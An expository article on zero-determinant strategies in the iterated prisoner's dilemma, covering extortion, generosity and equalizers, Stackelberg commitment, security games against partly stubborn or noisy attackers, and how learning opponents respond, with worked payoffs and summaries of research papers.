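Cooperating with a coin-tosser only lowers her payoff. She averages 3 in rounds when she defects and 1.5 in rounds when she cooperates, so her overall average is 3 minus 1.5 times the share of rounds in which she cooperates. That share is 0 if she always defects, 7/24 with extortion, 1/2 with tit-for-tat and 5/8 with strong generosity.

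A best replier cooperates only if doing so raises his own payoff. Against someone who always defects, it never does, so he defects too and both players earn 1. Against tit-for-tat, strong generosity or extortion, his best reply is steady cooperation. He then earns 3 against either of the first two and 1.91 against the extortioner, who earns 3.73.

None of the four strategies is best in both columns. If these were the only two kinds of opponent, she should always defect when she thinks the chance of facing the coin-tosser is above about 86 percent, and extort otherwise. Tit-for-tat would never be the right choice, since extortion earns more in both columns.

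That comparison makes extortion look better than it is, because neither opponent ever punishes the extortioner. Against grim trigger, she sooner or later defects after a round of mutual cooperation. Grim trigger then never cooperates again, and she averages 1 per round. Tit-for-tat would have averaged 3 against the same opponent.

### Committing first

The 3.73 in the last column assumes that she has fixed her strategy and he has adjusted his to suit it. Economists call the player who commits first a Stackelberg leader. A leader chooses the strategy that gives her the highest payoff once the follower has replied, and that strategy need not be a best reply to the follower's. Press and Dyson describe the extreme case as a player who has fixed her strategy "and then gone to lunch", so her opponent gains nothing by trying to change her mind.

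Extortion is close to the best possible commitment in this game. The follower can always guarantee himself 1, so no leader can leave him with less. The leader's best payoffs lie on the straight line between mutual cooperation, where each player gets 3, and cheating a cooperator, where she gets 5 and he gets 0. Along this line she gains two thirds of a point for each point he loses. Pushing him down from 3 to 1 therefore gives her 3 + 4/3, or about 4.33, which an extortioner approaches as she raises χ.

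The extortioner cannot push her opponent's payoff all the way down to 1, because he would then have no reason to cooperate. With an extortion factor of χ = 3, he gains 0.91 a round by always cooperating instead of always defecting. If he always cooperates, she earns 4.13 with χ = 10 and 4.31 with χ = 100, but his gain falls to 0.31 and 0.03. A perfect optimizer would still cooperate for 0.03, but a player who learns from a noisy record of his own earnings might never notice it. The commitment that is best for her in theory therefore depends most on an opponent who is good at finding best replies.

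An equalizer strategy is a poor choice for a leader, because every follower strategy is a best reply to it and the theory doesn't predict which one the follower will choose.

Two different claims about extortion are easy to confuse here. The payoff relation needs no cooperation or skill from him at all. Her 3.73 needs a follower who takes her strategy as settled and replies to it well. (Whether he would believe that it is settled is another question.)

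### Which strategies form an equilibrium

An extortioner and a player who always cooperates are not in equilibrium. The cooperator is playing a best reply, since no one can earn more than 1.91 against the extortioner, but the extortioner could earn 5 instead of 3.73 by always defecting.

No other memory-one strategy of his would fix this. To earn 1.91, he has to keep cooperating both after mutual cooperation and after she cheats him. But if he always cooperates after she cheats him, she can wait until he cooperates once and then cheat him forever.

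Two extortioners are not in equilibrium either. Each earns 1, and with χ = 3 either could raise this to 1.91 by always cooperating. An extortioner facing a generous player with the same factor of 3 earns 2.5 while the generous player earns 1.5, but the extortioner could earn 3 by always cooperating.

Two equalizers are always in Nash equilibrium, whatever targets they choose, because each player's strategy fixes the other's payoff. If she holds him at 2 and he holds her at 3, neither can gain by switching. But neither would lose by switching, so they have no incentive to stay.

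Suppose each player sets the other's payoff to the highest possible value, 3, and both start out cooperating. If one then defects in every round, he still earns 3, but the other's payoff drops to 0.5. In an online discussion of the original paper, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), Press suggested that two such players could agree on a treaty. Each would set the other's payoff to 3, and a player whose payoff fell could lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Press considered this more stable than both players using tit-for-tat, which guarantees equal scores but can leave both with low ones. The treaty also gives the players time to negotiate.

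She cannot always meet the terms exactly, since an equalizer can lower his payoff by at most 2 and he can lower hers by 2.5. The threat is still enough to deter a self-interested player, who gains nothing from cheating anyway. But it works only because she watches her payoff and changes her strategy when it drops, since a player who always uses the same equalizer cannot punish anyone.

Two generous players are in equilibrium. Each enforces a relation of the form 3 − hers = χ(3 − his), where "hers" is the generous player's payoff and "his" is her opponent's, and the two lines cross where both earn 3. Neither can gain by changing strategy, because no opponent of a generous player can average more than 3. If one player's change lowers the other's payoff below 3, his own falls below 3 too.

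Akin calls a strategy with this last feature good, and Hilbe and colleagues call it a partner strategy. Its user opens with cooperation, is never the first to defect, and earns less than 3 only when her opponent does too. Akin proved that a strategy that is never the first to defect is good when the two inequalities for sustaining mutual cooperation, ⅔·p₃ ≤ 1 − p₂ and p₄ ≤ 1 − p₂, are both strict. The generous strategies meet this condition. The equalizer with a target of 3 satisfies both inequalities with equality, so it supports an equilibrium but is not good. Win-stay, lose-shift also supports an equilibrium without being good, because it satisfies the second inequality with equality.

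The proof also lets us check a player's strategy against just two opponents, one who always defects and one who uses (0, 1, 1, 1), defecting after mutual cooperation and cooperating otherwise. If she cooperates after mutual cooperation and holds both of them below 3, nobody can earn 3 or more from her except by cooperating with her almost all the time. Strong generosity passes this check, since the two opponents earn 2.23 and 2.84 against it. Confirming that generosity is an equilibrium strategy is therefore much easier than finding a best reply to an arbitrary opponent.

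A strategy can be a partner and also never trail its opponent only in an endless game, where the first move doesn't affect the average payoff. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger do both there. If the game may end after any round, no strategy can do both, because a partner has to open with cooperation and a strategy that never trails has to open with defection. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search of endless-game strategies that remember three rounds and never randomize. A tiny fraction of them were "friendly rivals", which combine the two properties.

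### The same payoffs from the folk theorem

An extortioner with χ = 3 averages 3.73 per round and her opponent averages 1.91 if he plays his best reply, which is to always cooperate. By the folk theorem, an equilibrium can produce the same payoffs. Suppose that she defects in four fixed rounds out of every eleven, he always cooperates, and any departure from this schedule by either player triggers permanent defection. The payoffs are the same because an extortioner with χ = 3 defects equally often against full cooperation. Neither player has a reason to depart, because both would then average at most 1.

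The two arrangements sustain their payoffs differently. Under the timetable, each player restrains the other. She does not defect in a fifth round because he would stop cooperating for good. Under extortion, nothing he does restrains her, and he cooperates only because defecting would reduce his own gain. If she could choose her strategy again, she would therefore abandon extortion against always cooperate, but she would keep to the timetable.

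The timetable strategy also does better than extortion in the payoff table. A coin-tosser soon breaks the timetable, so the player using it defects from then on and averages 3, compared with 2.56 from extortion. A best replier who knows the timetable follows it, and the player averages 3.73. Over a long game, she never trails her opponent and is guaranteed an average of at least 1. The only listed property she lacks is a fixed payoff relation, and it is unclear what she would gain from one.

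An opponent might be willing to cooperate if he knew it paid, but not know the sequence of moves a Nash equilibrium expects. If the equilibrium punishes deviations with permanent defection, defecting by chance in the first round ends cooperation for good, and nothing he tries later will show him what he missed. If he instead faces an extortioner with cooperation probabilities (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), he can cooperate even after a thousand rounds of mutual defection and she will cooperate in the next round with probability 7/26. His average payoff rises with hers as he keeps cooperating, so he can learn that cooperation pays without understanding her strategy. Against an opponent who never responds to anything, always defecting is better for her than extortion.

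Hilbe and colleagues report that economists were more skeptical of zero-determinant strategies than others were. The economists thought the folk theorem had already shown that a player can push a rational opponent to accept any feasible division that gives the opponent more than P, and that the new strategies merely did this with a shorter memory. Hilbe and colleagues see a subtle difference. Folk theorems assume that players want to maximize their payoffs, but the results about zero-determinant and partner strategies hold even if a player has no idea what her opponent wants.

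Grim trigger is a partner strategy in any game where some memory-one strategy is one, so trigger strategies are hard to improve on when the aim is an equilibrium. At the usual payoffs, grim trigger is a partner strategy when the chance of another round is more than 1/2, while tit-for-tat needs a chance of more than 2/3.

### The dispute over "dominate"

The title of Press and Dyson's paper refers to strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent". In game theory, one strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Extortion does not dominate always defecting in this sense, because it earns less against a coin-tosser and against someone who always cooperates (3.73 instead of 5 in the latter case).

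Much of the public reaction interpreted Press and Dyson's result loosely. In a 2012 discussion with them, William Poundstone, who had written a book on the prisoner's dilemma, summed it up as showing that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". Shulman found the paper astounding but objected strongly to this reading. Tit-for-tat owed its reputation to computer tournaments in which each strategy played many others and the highest total score won. It did well without ever outscoring an opponent in a single match. Shulman argued that extortion can win matches, as can always defecting, but that neither fact affects whether tit-for-tat collects the most points.

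Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament of about twenty strategies. Always defect won the most matches but scored the fewest total points, and an extortionate strategy with an extortion factor of 2 came second in matches won and second to last in points. A generous zero-determinant strategy had the highest total, though Shulman noted that it beat an older forgiving version of tit-for-tat by only about one percentage point, too small a margin to show much. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat scores 5 to 0 in the first round and 1 to 1 in every later round, so it wins the match by only five points.

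The paper supports a narrower claim than its title. Press and Dyson make the claim only about an evolutionary player, who tries to raise his own score without considering the extortioner's strategy. The extortioner comes out ahead of him, and whenever he raises his own score, hers rises by more. They exclude opponents who do consider her strategy, and describe the game with such an opponent as an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can refuse it at a cost to both. They also acknowledge that they had not proved that his improvements must always lead to full cooperation, though numerical trials made this seem likely. "Dominate" is therefore defensible but a poor choice of word, since a player who always defects also comes out ahead. The difference with extortion is that an opponent who pursues his own interest also raises the extortioner's score.

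In their comment on the paper, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak raised what they called a quibble about meaning, that the opponents adapt but do not evolve, because only populations evolve. In a population, successful strategies become common and begin to meet copies of themselves, and two extortioners who meet earn only 1 each.

Adami and Hintze looked for dominance in this population sense by treating "equalizer" and some other strategy as the two moves of a new game. An equalizer holds every opponent to the same payoff, including another equalizer, so a player who meets one earns the same with either strategy. An equalizer can therefore be at most weakly dominant, meaning that it does as well as the alternative against one kind of player and better against the other. It isn't even weakly dominant over win-stay, lose-shift. The equalizer with a target of 2 beats that strategy by 2.45 to 2,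 but two players using win-stay, lose-shift earn 3 each.

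## Opponents who partly ignore incentives

A leader who commits to a strategy earns its full value only if the follower answers with a best reply. *Zero-determinant strategy in stochastic Stackelberg asymmetric security game* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2023) compares the equilibrium strategy with a zero-determinant strategy when the follower gives a best reply only some of the time. In every round of the game, a defender guards one of two targets and an attacker strikes one of them. The defender does best when she guards the target he strikes, and the attacker does best when he strikes the unguarded one. Here is an example, with the defender's payoff first.

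| | He strikes target 1 | He strikes target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She guards target 1 | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| She guards target 2 | −6, 4 | 0, 0 |

Equilibrium play prescribes the strong Stackelberg strategy, which is her best commitment if he observes it, plays a best reply and breaks ties in her favor. In the example, she guards target 1 in two thirds of rounds, chosen at random. He then expects 4/3 from either target, because he has a one-third chance of 4 at target 1 and a two-thirds chance of 2 at target 2. If he breaks the tie in her favor, he strikes target 2 and she loses 4/3 a round. No other commitment does better against a best reply, because he can always expect at least 4/3 a round and she never loses less than he gains.

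In Cheng and colleagues' model, the attacker plays a best reply to the defender's strategy with probability λ. Otherwise he follows a stubborn strategy, which keeps striking target 1 whatever she does. At λ = 1 he is a perfect follower, and at λ = 0 he always plays the stubborn strategy. One of their examples is a hostile drone that loses sight of the defender over forest and sees her clearly over open ground.

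### Which relations the defender can enforce

A zero-determinant strategy in this game specifies the probability that she guards target 1 after each of the four outcomes. She can enforce a relation between the payoffs only under Ueda's condition, which requires that the combination of payoffs is never positive when she guards one target and never negative when she guards the other. Cheng and colleagues express this geometrically, with the four payoff pairs plotted as points. She has a zero-determinant strategy if the two points for guarding target 2 lie on the same side of the line through the two points for guarding target 1. The example meets this condition, and she can fix his gain at any share of her loss from two thirds to the whole.

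In all of these relations the attacker gains when the defender loses, and the same is true in any two-target game where the attacker's payoff from each target is higher when it is unguarded. To make the payoffs rise together, she would have to hold his payoff minus some positive multiple of hers constant. Moving her guard from target 1 to target 2 raises that combination if he strikes target 1, since he gains and she loses, and lowers it if he strikes target 2. Because the effect depends on which target he strikes, she can't hold the combination constant. A defender in an ordinary security game therefore can't make her opponent's self-interest work for her, as an extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma can.

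The rule (1, 1, q, 0), with q above zero, produces the relation that sets his gain equal to her loss. The four numbers are her chances of guarding target 1 after each outcome, reading the table row by row. Once she guards target 1, she never leaves it. The relation then holds because in every round either both get 0 or she gets −2 and he gets 2.

### A bounded loss and a gain

Against a perfect follower, no zero-determinant strategy can beat the strong Stackelberg strategy, which is by definition the best commitment. Cheng and colleagues prove that the loss from using a zero-determinant strategy instead is bounded. The attacker moves to the end of the line that is best for him and worst for the defender, so she should choose the line on which that end is least bad for her. There she gets her payoff from guarding target 1 while he strikes target 2. In the example, she loses 2 a round instead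 of 1.33.

A bounded loss need not be a small one, and here she loses half as much again. The loss disappears if the attacker gains at least as much from target 1 when it is guarded as when it is not, but few security problems look like that. (The printed theorem states this condition in the defender's payoffs, where it would always hold. The proof uses the attacker's.)

The order reverses against an attacker who acts purely from habit. The Stackelberg defender leaves target 1 open a third of the time because she expects the attacker to respond to the risk of being caught. If he strikes target 1 regardless, she loses 2 a round, while a defender who always guards target 1 loses nothing.

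If the attacker follows his habit in a fraction 1 − λ of rounds, the zero-determinant defender in the example loses 2λ a round and the Stackelberg defender loses 2 − 2λ/3. These losses are equal at λ = 3/4, so the zero-determinant defender loses less against any attacker who follows his habit more than a quarter of the time.

Cheng and colleagues' general theorems rank the strategies when λ is close enough to 0 or 1, but leave a middle range undecided. Each long-run payoff is a ratio of determinants, and λ enters every determinant twice, so a comparison of two strategies contains powers of λ up to the fourth. The λ⁴ term represents the loss against a best reply, and the (1 − λ)⁴ term represents the gain against habit. Cheng and colleagues could only bound the terms in between from above, so their theorems apply where one of the end terms outweighs that bound.

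### The two experiments

The first experiment simulates moving-target defense, in which a defender keeps shifting her protection between systems. The payoffs include her cost of moving it and the attacker's cost of invading, and he observes her strategy directly. The Stackelberg strategy did better at every setting against a best-replying attacker, and the zero-determinant strategy did better at every setting against a stubborn one. With mixed attackers, the zero-determinant strategy was always ahead when λ was below 0.21 and the Stackelberg strategy was always ahead when λ was above 0.78. Between those values, neither was consistently ahead.

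In the second experiment, a system administrator faces a jammer or an eavesdropper who sees only the history of moves and has to learn his best reply. Cheng and colleagues tested two ways for him to learn. With fictitious play, the attacker counts how often the administrator chose each target after each outcome and replies to those frequencies. With Q-learning, he estimates the value of each strike after each outcome and updates the estimates from his own results. Under both methods, the zero-determinant strategy earned more on average at λ = 0.1 and 0.2, and the Stackelberg strategy earned more at λ = 0.8 and 0.9, by a margin Cheng and colleagues call small. They also plotted the moves at λ = 0.1, where the zero-determinant defender was at the attacker's target more often.

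So the ordering still holds when the attacker learns her strategy from play, at least near the extremes. But both experiments use simulated attackers that fit the theorem's assumptions and have only the one habit the defender's strategy was designed for.

### What makes a zero-determinant strategy suitable

The strategy that wins near λ = 0 permanently guards target 1, which the attacker habitually strikes. This is the best reply to the habit, much as always defecting was the best reply to the coin-tosser, and any defender who knew of the habit would do the same. The strategy's payoff relation contributes nothing to the win.

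The defender has to know the attacker's habit. If he habitually strikes target 2 instead, she loses 2 a round with the same rule, compared with only 1.33 with the Stackelberg strategy. Another zero-determinant rule keeps her at target 2 once she gets there. With that rule she completely stops the attacker who strikes target 2, but loses 6 a round against one who strikes target 1. Both rules enforce their payoff relations perfectly against both attackers.

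The model also assumes that the attacker has one fixed habit. If he varies his target but ignores the defender entirely, her best choice in the example is still simple. She should guard target 1 whenever it draws more than a quarter of the strikes, and target 2 otherwise. She could estimate that share by watching him, but she would then be modeling her opponent, which the zero-determinant guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

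Researchers studying games such as poker already had a method for such an opponent. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the restricted Nash response, in which a player assumes that her opponent follows a known fixed strategy with probability p and otherwise plays rationally, knowing her assumption. She then solves for an equilibrium of this modified game. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) presents the method as a compromise between equilibrium play, which ignores the opponent's weaknesses, and a best reply to a model of him, which he can exploit if the model is wrong.

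In the security example, with p = 1 − λ, the restricted Nash response is to guard target 1 two thirds of the time when p is below 1/4 and all of the time when p is above 1/4. It switches at the point where the zero-determinant strategy overtakes the Stackelberg one, and computing it requires knowing the same two facts, the opponent's habit and how often he follows it. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) mentions a later variant by Damer and Gini that adds a safety margin, which lets a player limit her worst case by exploiting the prediction less.

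With many targets, the remaining argument for zero-determinant strategies is that they are easy to compute. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any number of targets, K, against an attacker who always plays a best reply. In that setting, a zero-determinant strategy never beats the Stackelberg strategy and matches it only for particular payoffs. But the computation needed to find the best zero-determinant strategy grows roughly as K³, whereas the exact Stackelberg calculation for the repeated game grows exponentially in the worst case. The extension does not cover the many-target game against a partly stubborn attacker, which the 2023 paper left as an open problem.

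### Modeling the attacker as noisy

The quantal response model instead assumes that the attacker responds to incentives, but imperfectly. He chooses each target with probability proportional to e raised to the power of his precision times his expected payoff there. Precision is a number that the literature also calls λ. At precision 0 he picks at random, and as precision grows he approaches a best reply. He makes a mistake less often the more payoff it loses him, whereas a stubborn attacker makes mistakes at the same rate regardless of the loss.

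A defender can calculate her best commitment against such an attacker. In the example, with a precision of 1, it is to guard target 1 about four fifths of the time. The table gives her average loss per round.

| She guards target 1 | Best reply | Half habit (λ = ½) | Pure habit | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the time (Stackelberg) | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Four fifths of the time (quantal) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
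| Always (zero-determinant) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.76 |

Each strategy does best against the attacker it was built for. The quantal commitment is never the worst of the three, and it gives the defender some protection against a stubborn attacker even though she did not plan for one. The Stackelberg strategy does poorly in the last column because it leaves the attacker indifferent between the targets and relies on him picking the one she prefers, whereas a noisy attacker splits his strikes evenly.

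Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, found that these ties account for most of the difference in a more realistic problem, placing decoys in computer networks with real software vulnerabilities. The quantal commitment beat the Stackelberg one in all 144 combinations they tried of network, scoring system, assumed precision and true precision. Under one scoring system, the margin in the larger of the two networks was only 0.03 to 0.49 points on losses of about 77. Under the other, the Stackelberg strategy's predicted loss was 63, but its actual loss was about 80.

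They also tested the quantal commitment against attackers who did not fit the quantal model. It lost narrowly, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, to attackers who chose what they took to be the single best target. One of these played an exact best reply most of the time and picked at random otherwise, which is the λ mixture with a random habit. Commitment against a noisy attacker is therefore not a good substitute for knowing the habit. The game was played only once, so the attackers could not learn.

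Evidence from people favors the noisy model over perfect rationality. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, note that deployed security systems such as ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS assumed perfectly rational adversaries. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, ran an online game modeled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Their version of quantal response replaced expected payoff with a weighted sum of the chance of being caught, the reward and the penalty. In all 22 games, a commitment based on this model did better against 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit than one that assumed perfect rationality, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

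Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 people playing ten games. They then compared the resulting strategy with MATCH, which does not predict the attacker's mistakes and only limits how much the defender can lose from each one relative to what the attacker loses. Against online workers, the modeled strategy was significantly better in 13 games and worse in one. Against the intelligence specialists, with the same weights, the counts were six and three. In a larger game with 24 targets, they were eight and three with the old weights, and eleven and one after the researchers re-estimated the weights from 388 new choices. An earlier comparison had found that MATCH did better than plain quantal response, so modeling the attacker's mistakes helps only if the model is roughly accurate.

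All of these methods need the attacker's payoffs. They differ in what else the defender has to know.

| Approach | What she must know about his behavior |
|---|---|
| Stackelberg commitment | That he observes her strategy and finds his best reply |
| Zero-determinant strategy | Nothing, to enforce a relation; his habit and roughly how often he follows it, to choose a useful one |
| Restricted Nash response | His habit and how often he follows it |
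| Quantal commitment | How precisely he chooses, and what he weighs, usually from data on similar people |
| MATCH | Nothing, but she must decide how much risk to accept |

### The same mixture in the prisoner's dilemma

The zero-determinant player needs less information in the prisoner's dilemma because she can make the two payoffs rise together. Suppose the opponent plays a best reply half the time and otherwise follows a habit, either always defecting or always cooperating. As before, his best reply is to cooperate only when it pays. Against grim trigger, that means cooperating until he has triggered her permanent defection. Her average payoffs are as follows.

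| Her strategy | His habit is to defect | His habit is to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 3 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 3 |
| Extortion, χ = 3 | 2.56 | 3.73 |

The extortioner earns more than the three equilibrium strategies do, without needing to know her opponent's habit. Her payoff rises because half of his play responds to incentives, and the other half cannot make her earn less than he does.

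If an opponent cooperates out of habit and plays a best reply less than about 32 percent of the time, a player earns more by always defecting than by extorting him, since most of his cooperation no longer depends on what she does. The advantage of extortion also requires that, when he does respond to her play, he makes an exact best reply from the start and accepts 1.91 a round.

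## Opponents who learn

The analysis of the extortioner's lead over a half-rational opponent assumed that the opponent's rational half found its best reply at once. Most people and programs find a good reply by trial and error, if they find one at all. Press and Dyson call an opponent who adapts in this way "evolutionary". The argument for extorting such an opponent has four steps.

1. She keeps to a rule that makes her gain above 1 three times his.
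2. Any change of his that raises his average by 0.1 therefore raises hers by 0.3.
3. He keeps making changes that raise his average, so both averages climb.
4. He stops only where no change helps him. If the only such place is the top of the line, he ends up earning 1.91 and she earns 3.73.

The first two steps follow from the payoff relation for any opponent. The other two require an opponent who finds improvements from any starting strategy and does not get stuck at a local maximum below his best payoff.

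### The first step away from defection

Permanent defection is the worst starting point for him, because the extortioner then defects permanently too and he sees no sign that another choice might be better. Suppose he cooperates once and then goes back to defecting. She defects in the round where he cooperates, so he gets 0 instead of 1. Under the rule (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), she cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and each time she cooperates while he defects, she does so again with probability 1/2. The expected number of rounds in which she cooperates is therefore 7/13, and each one gives him 5 instead of 1. He loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 28/13 on average afterwards, for a net gain of 15/13, or about 1.15 points.

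Press and Dyson reached this quantity by calculus, as the rate at which his average payoff rises when he starts to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection. Their general formula is

(T − S)(S + T − 2P) / [(P − S) + χ(T − P)],

which comes to 15/(4χ + 1) at the usual payoffs. With χ = 10 a gesture is worth 0.37 points, and with χ = 100 it is worth 0.04. It stays positive however much she demands, provided that S + T is greater than 2P. The reason for that condition is easiest to see with tit-for-tat, which repays each gesture exactly once. He gives up P − S when he cooperates alone and gains T − P when she does, so the exchange pays only if the second amount is larger.

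His payoff keeps rising from there. The next table shows the same extortioner against an opponent who cooperates at random at a fixed rate, regardless of the previous round.

| His rate of cooperation | His payoff | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.67 |
| 40% | 1.43 | 2.28 |
| 60% | 1.61 | 2.83 |
| 80% | 1.77 | 3.32 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

### Every upward path reaches the top

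That table shows one of many routes open to an opponent who can adjust four probabilities. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with χ = 5 against an opponent who took small steps, each of which raised his payoff. That condition does not determine how far he moves each probability, since he may find it easier to change how he reacts to being cheated than how he reacts to mutual defection, so they tried ten arbitrary weightings of the four. In all ten runs, the extortioner ended with 3.94 and the opponent with 1.59, the most that either can earn under that relation. A much larger number of runs that they did not plot ended the same way.

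Press and Dyson conjectured that an opponent who adapts his strategy to raise his own payoff has some path to his maximum payoff against a zero-determinant strategy. In *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Chen and Zinger (2014) proved that every adapting path leads there, so he cannot get stuck at a lower payoff. They define an adapting path as a smooth change in his strategy along which his payoff always rises and which does not stop while his payoff could still rise. Their theorem covers every zero-determinant strategy with an upward-sloping line, including the generous ones and tit-for-tat, in any prisoner's dilemma where S + T lies between 2P and 2R.

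Chen and Zinger prove that raising any of his four probabilities of cooperating never lowers his payoff, and that raising at least one of them increases it. They multiplied the payoff's rate of change with respect to each probability by a positive quantity and found that the result splits into simple factors. Each factor is a straight-line function of any one of the other probabilities when the rest are held fixed, so its extreme values occur at the corners, where each probability is 0 or 1. They therefore only had to check eight corners for each rate, and none had the wrong sign.

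The learning opponent only has to cooperate after every round in which he cooperated. Once he has cooperated, he never reaches the situations in which he might still defect, so he need not learn to cooperate in every circumstance. If the zero-determinant player's rule always cooperates after mutual cooperation, as the generous rules do, he only has to do the same.

Chen and Zinger assumed an endless game. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2021), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, extended the result to players who value later rounds less, or equivalently to games that may end after any round. Such a game might end before an extortioner reciprocates a first gesture, but she also has to react more strongly to enforce her relation. If she opens with defection, the stronger reaction exactly offsets that risk, so with χ = 3 the gesture is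 still worth 15/13.

### False summits

The theorem's bounds on S + T matter. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, simulated prisoner's dilemmas outside those bounds, with learners who always step in the steepest uphill direction. In one such game, T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, so mutual defection is nearly as good as mutual cooperation and being cheated is much worse than either. S + T is 5 and 2P is 6, so a learner loses points by making cooperative gestures. Mirani and McAvoy tried 100 upward-sloping zero-determinant strategies in this game, each against 100 random starting strategies. Against every zero-determinant strategy, some learners ended in permanent defection, about 15 percent on average.

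Violating the upper bound does less harm. When S + T exceeds 2R, the players do best by taking turns defecting, but a learner can settle for steady cooperation without discovering this. With T = 7, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, about 84 percent of 100,000 learners facing one fair zero-determinant strategy reached the best available payoff of 2.79 each. The rest got 2.67 or 2.

Within the bounds, a strategy that fixes no payoff relation can be much worse at leading a learner to cooperate. Mirani and McAvoy give the example of the rule (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015) at the usual payoffs. A learner who always cooperates with a player using this rule earns 2.57, compared with 1.91 against the extortioner, and she earns 3.29. Even so, about 61 percent of 100,000 learners ended up defecting permanently, which left both players with about 1. When both players are defecting, a single cooperative move loses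 the learner a point and raises her chance of cooperating in the next round only from 1.5 to 1.8 percent, so small experiments with cooperation lower his payoff. He would have to start cooperating a great deal all at once to find out that he can earn more that way.

In another of their examples, the learner could end at any of three points, which paid him 1.81, 1.85 or 1.87 and paid her 0.80, 3.77 or 2.83, respectively. The worst point for her was also the most common. His payoff is nearly optimal in every case, but hers depends on where he began. If she enforces a linear relation between their payoffs, points that are nearly equal for him are also nearly equal for her, unless χ is very large.

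A minority of the 1,000 ordinary memory-one strategies that Mirani and McAvoy sampled produced such landscapes. Still, they reasonably take these examples to show that, contrary to what some theorists had assumed, a selfish opponent may never find the point a player wants, even if she shapes the range of possible payoffs well.

Equalizers are the one zero-determinant family that gives a learning opponent no way to raise his payoff, which is the same whatever he does. Press and Dyson suggest that a player could still use one to reward any habit of his she chose, by raising and lowering her target for his payoff according to some feature of his last thousand moves. They add that she would have to change the target slowly, because she can judge his behavior only by averaging over many rounds, and her adjustments might otherwise interfere with his.

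### How much he has to try

Both the simulations and the theorem assume that the learner knows exactly which changes raise his payoff. A real learner has to infer this from his results, which are hard to interpret when he plays an extortioner. If she uses the rule (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), she defects again with probability 19/26 after a round in which he cooperated and she defected, so an opponent who tries cooperating three or four times will often get nothing back.

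Cooperating gains him points on average because the rare successes are large, but he needs many trials to see this. The net gain from one gesture averages 1.15 points with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so he needs roughly 64 gestures before the average gain is two standard errors above zero. If she demands ten times his gain instead of three times, and again reacts half as strongly as the relation allows, he needs over 400.

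She can make his task easier with the sharper rule that fixes the same relation, (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), which repays a gesture with one round of cooperation more than half the time. The average gain is still 15/13, but the results vary much less, and about 12 gestures are enough. How strongly she reacts doesn't affect her payoff against a perfect optimizer, but it matters a good deal if he learns from experience and might give up.

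Taking larger random trial steps does not reliably free a learner from false summits. Mirani and McAvoy tested this against 100 ordinary memory-one strategies that had trapped some of their hill-climbers. They gave the learner random trial steps instead and made the steps larger in nine stages. About half of these increases raised his average final payoff, and 16 percent lowered it. It helped more when the learner sometimes made the opposite move to the one he intended. Every run then ended at his best payoff (to two decimal places), in 500 starts against each of 1,000 strategies in each of three games. These errors make every situation occur now and then, so he always gets some information about how to respond to it. But some runs stayed near a false summit for a long time before they escaped, and an actual relationship might end before then.

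### Learners who judge each move separately

The adapting opponent compares how well he would do in the long run with different strategies. Many standard learning algorithms make a narrower comparison. They take the other player's past moves as given and compute how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single move in every round. This difference is the learner's regret, and a no-regret learner is one whose average regret shrinks to zero as the game goes on.

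By this measure, an extortioner's opponent should never cooperate. In each round where he cooperated, he would have earned 2 more by defecting if she cooperated and 1 more if she defected. Each cooperation therefore adds at least 1 to his regret, which he can eliminate only by giving up cooperation almost entirely. Both players then earn 1. A generous player with χ = 3 earns only 0.69 against him. His arithmetic is correct, but he mistakenly holds her moves fixed, when she would have moved differently if he had defected throughout.

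The learner would come to cooperate if he applied the same method to whole strategies, trying each one long enough for the extortioner's responses to affect his results. The guarantee that he improves in step 3 therefore depends on what he compares, which the extortioner cannot see or choose.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), Deng, Schneider and Sivan asked how much a player can earn against a no-regret learner in a game repeated many times. Under mild conditions, she can earn at least about as much per round as she would by committing to one fixed mixture of moves in a single round. If he has only two moves, she can earn no more than that, which in the prisoner's dilemma is 1. If he has more than two and uses one of the common algorithms that favor whatever has worked best on average so far, there are games in which she can earn strictly more. She does this by leading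 him toward a move that his past results recommend, then profiting while his averages catch up. This requires knowing his learning rule, whereas a zero-determinant player can enforce her relation without knowing it.

A learner may also want something other than his own payoff. An extortioner's lead grows as the learner's payoff rises above 1, so a learner who cares only about closing the gap will move down the line, in the same kind of small steps, until both earn 1, the opposite of what the extortioner intended. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* found that selfish learning does not account for how people play when fairness and payoff conflict, so this case is not unusual.

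### When she learns too

All the results about adapting paths assume that she keeps her strategy fixed. If she also changes it whenever doing so raises her payoff, she will not remain an extortioner for long. Once he cooperates unconditionally, she can earn more than 3.73 a round, up to 5, by defecting more often. He then learns to defect, and she loses the gains from his cooperation.

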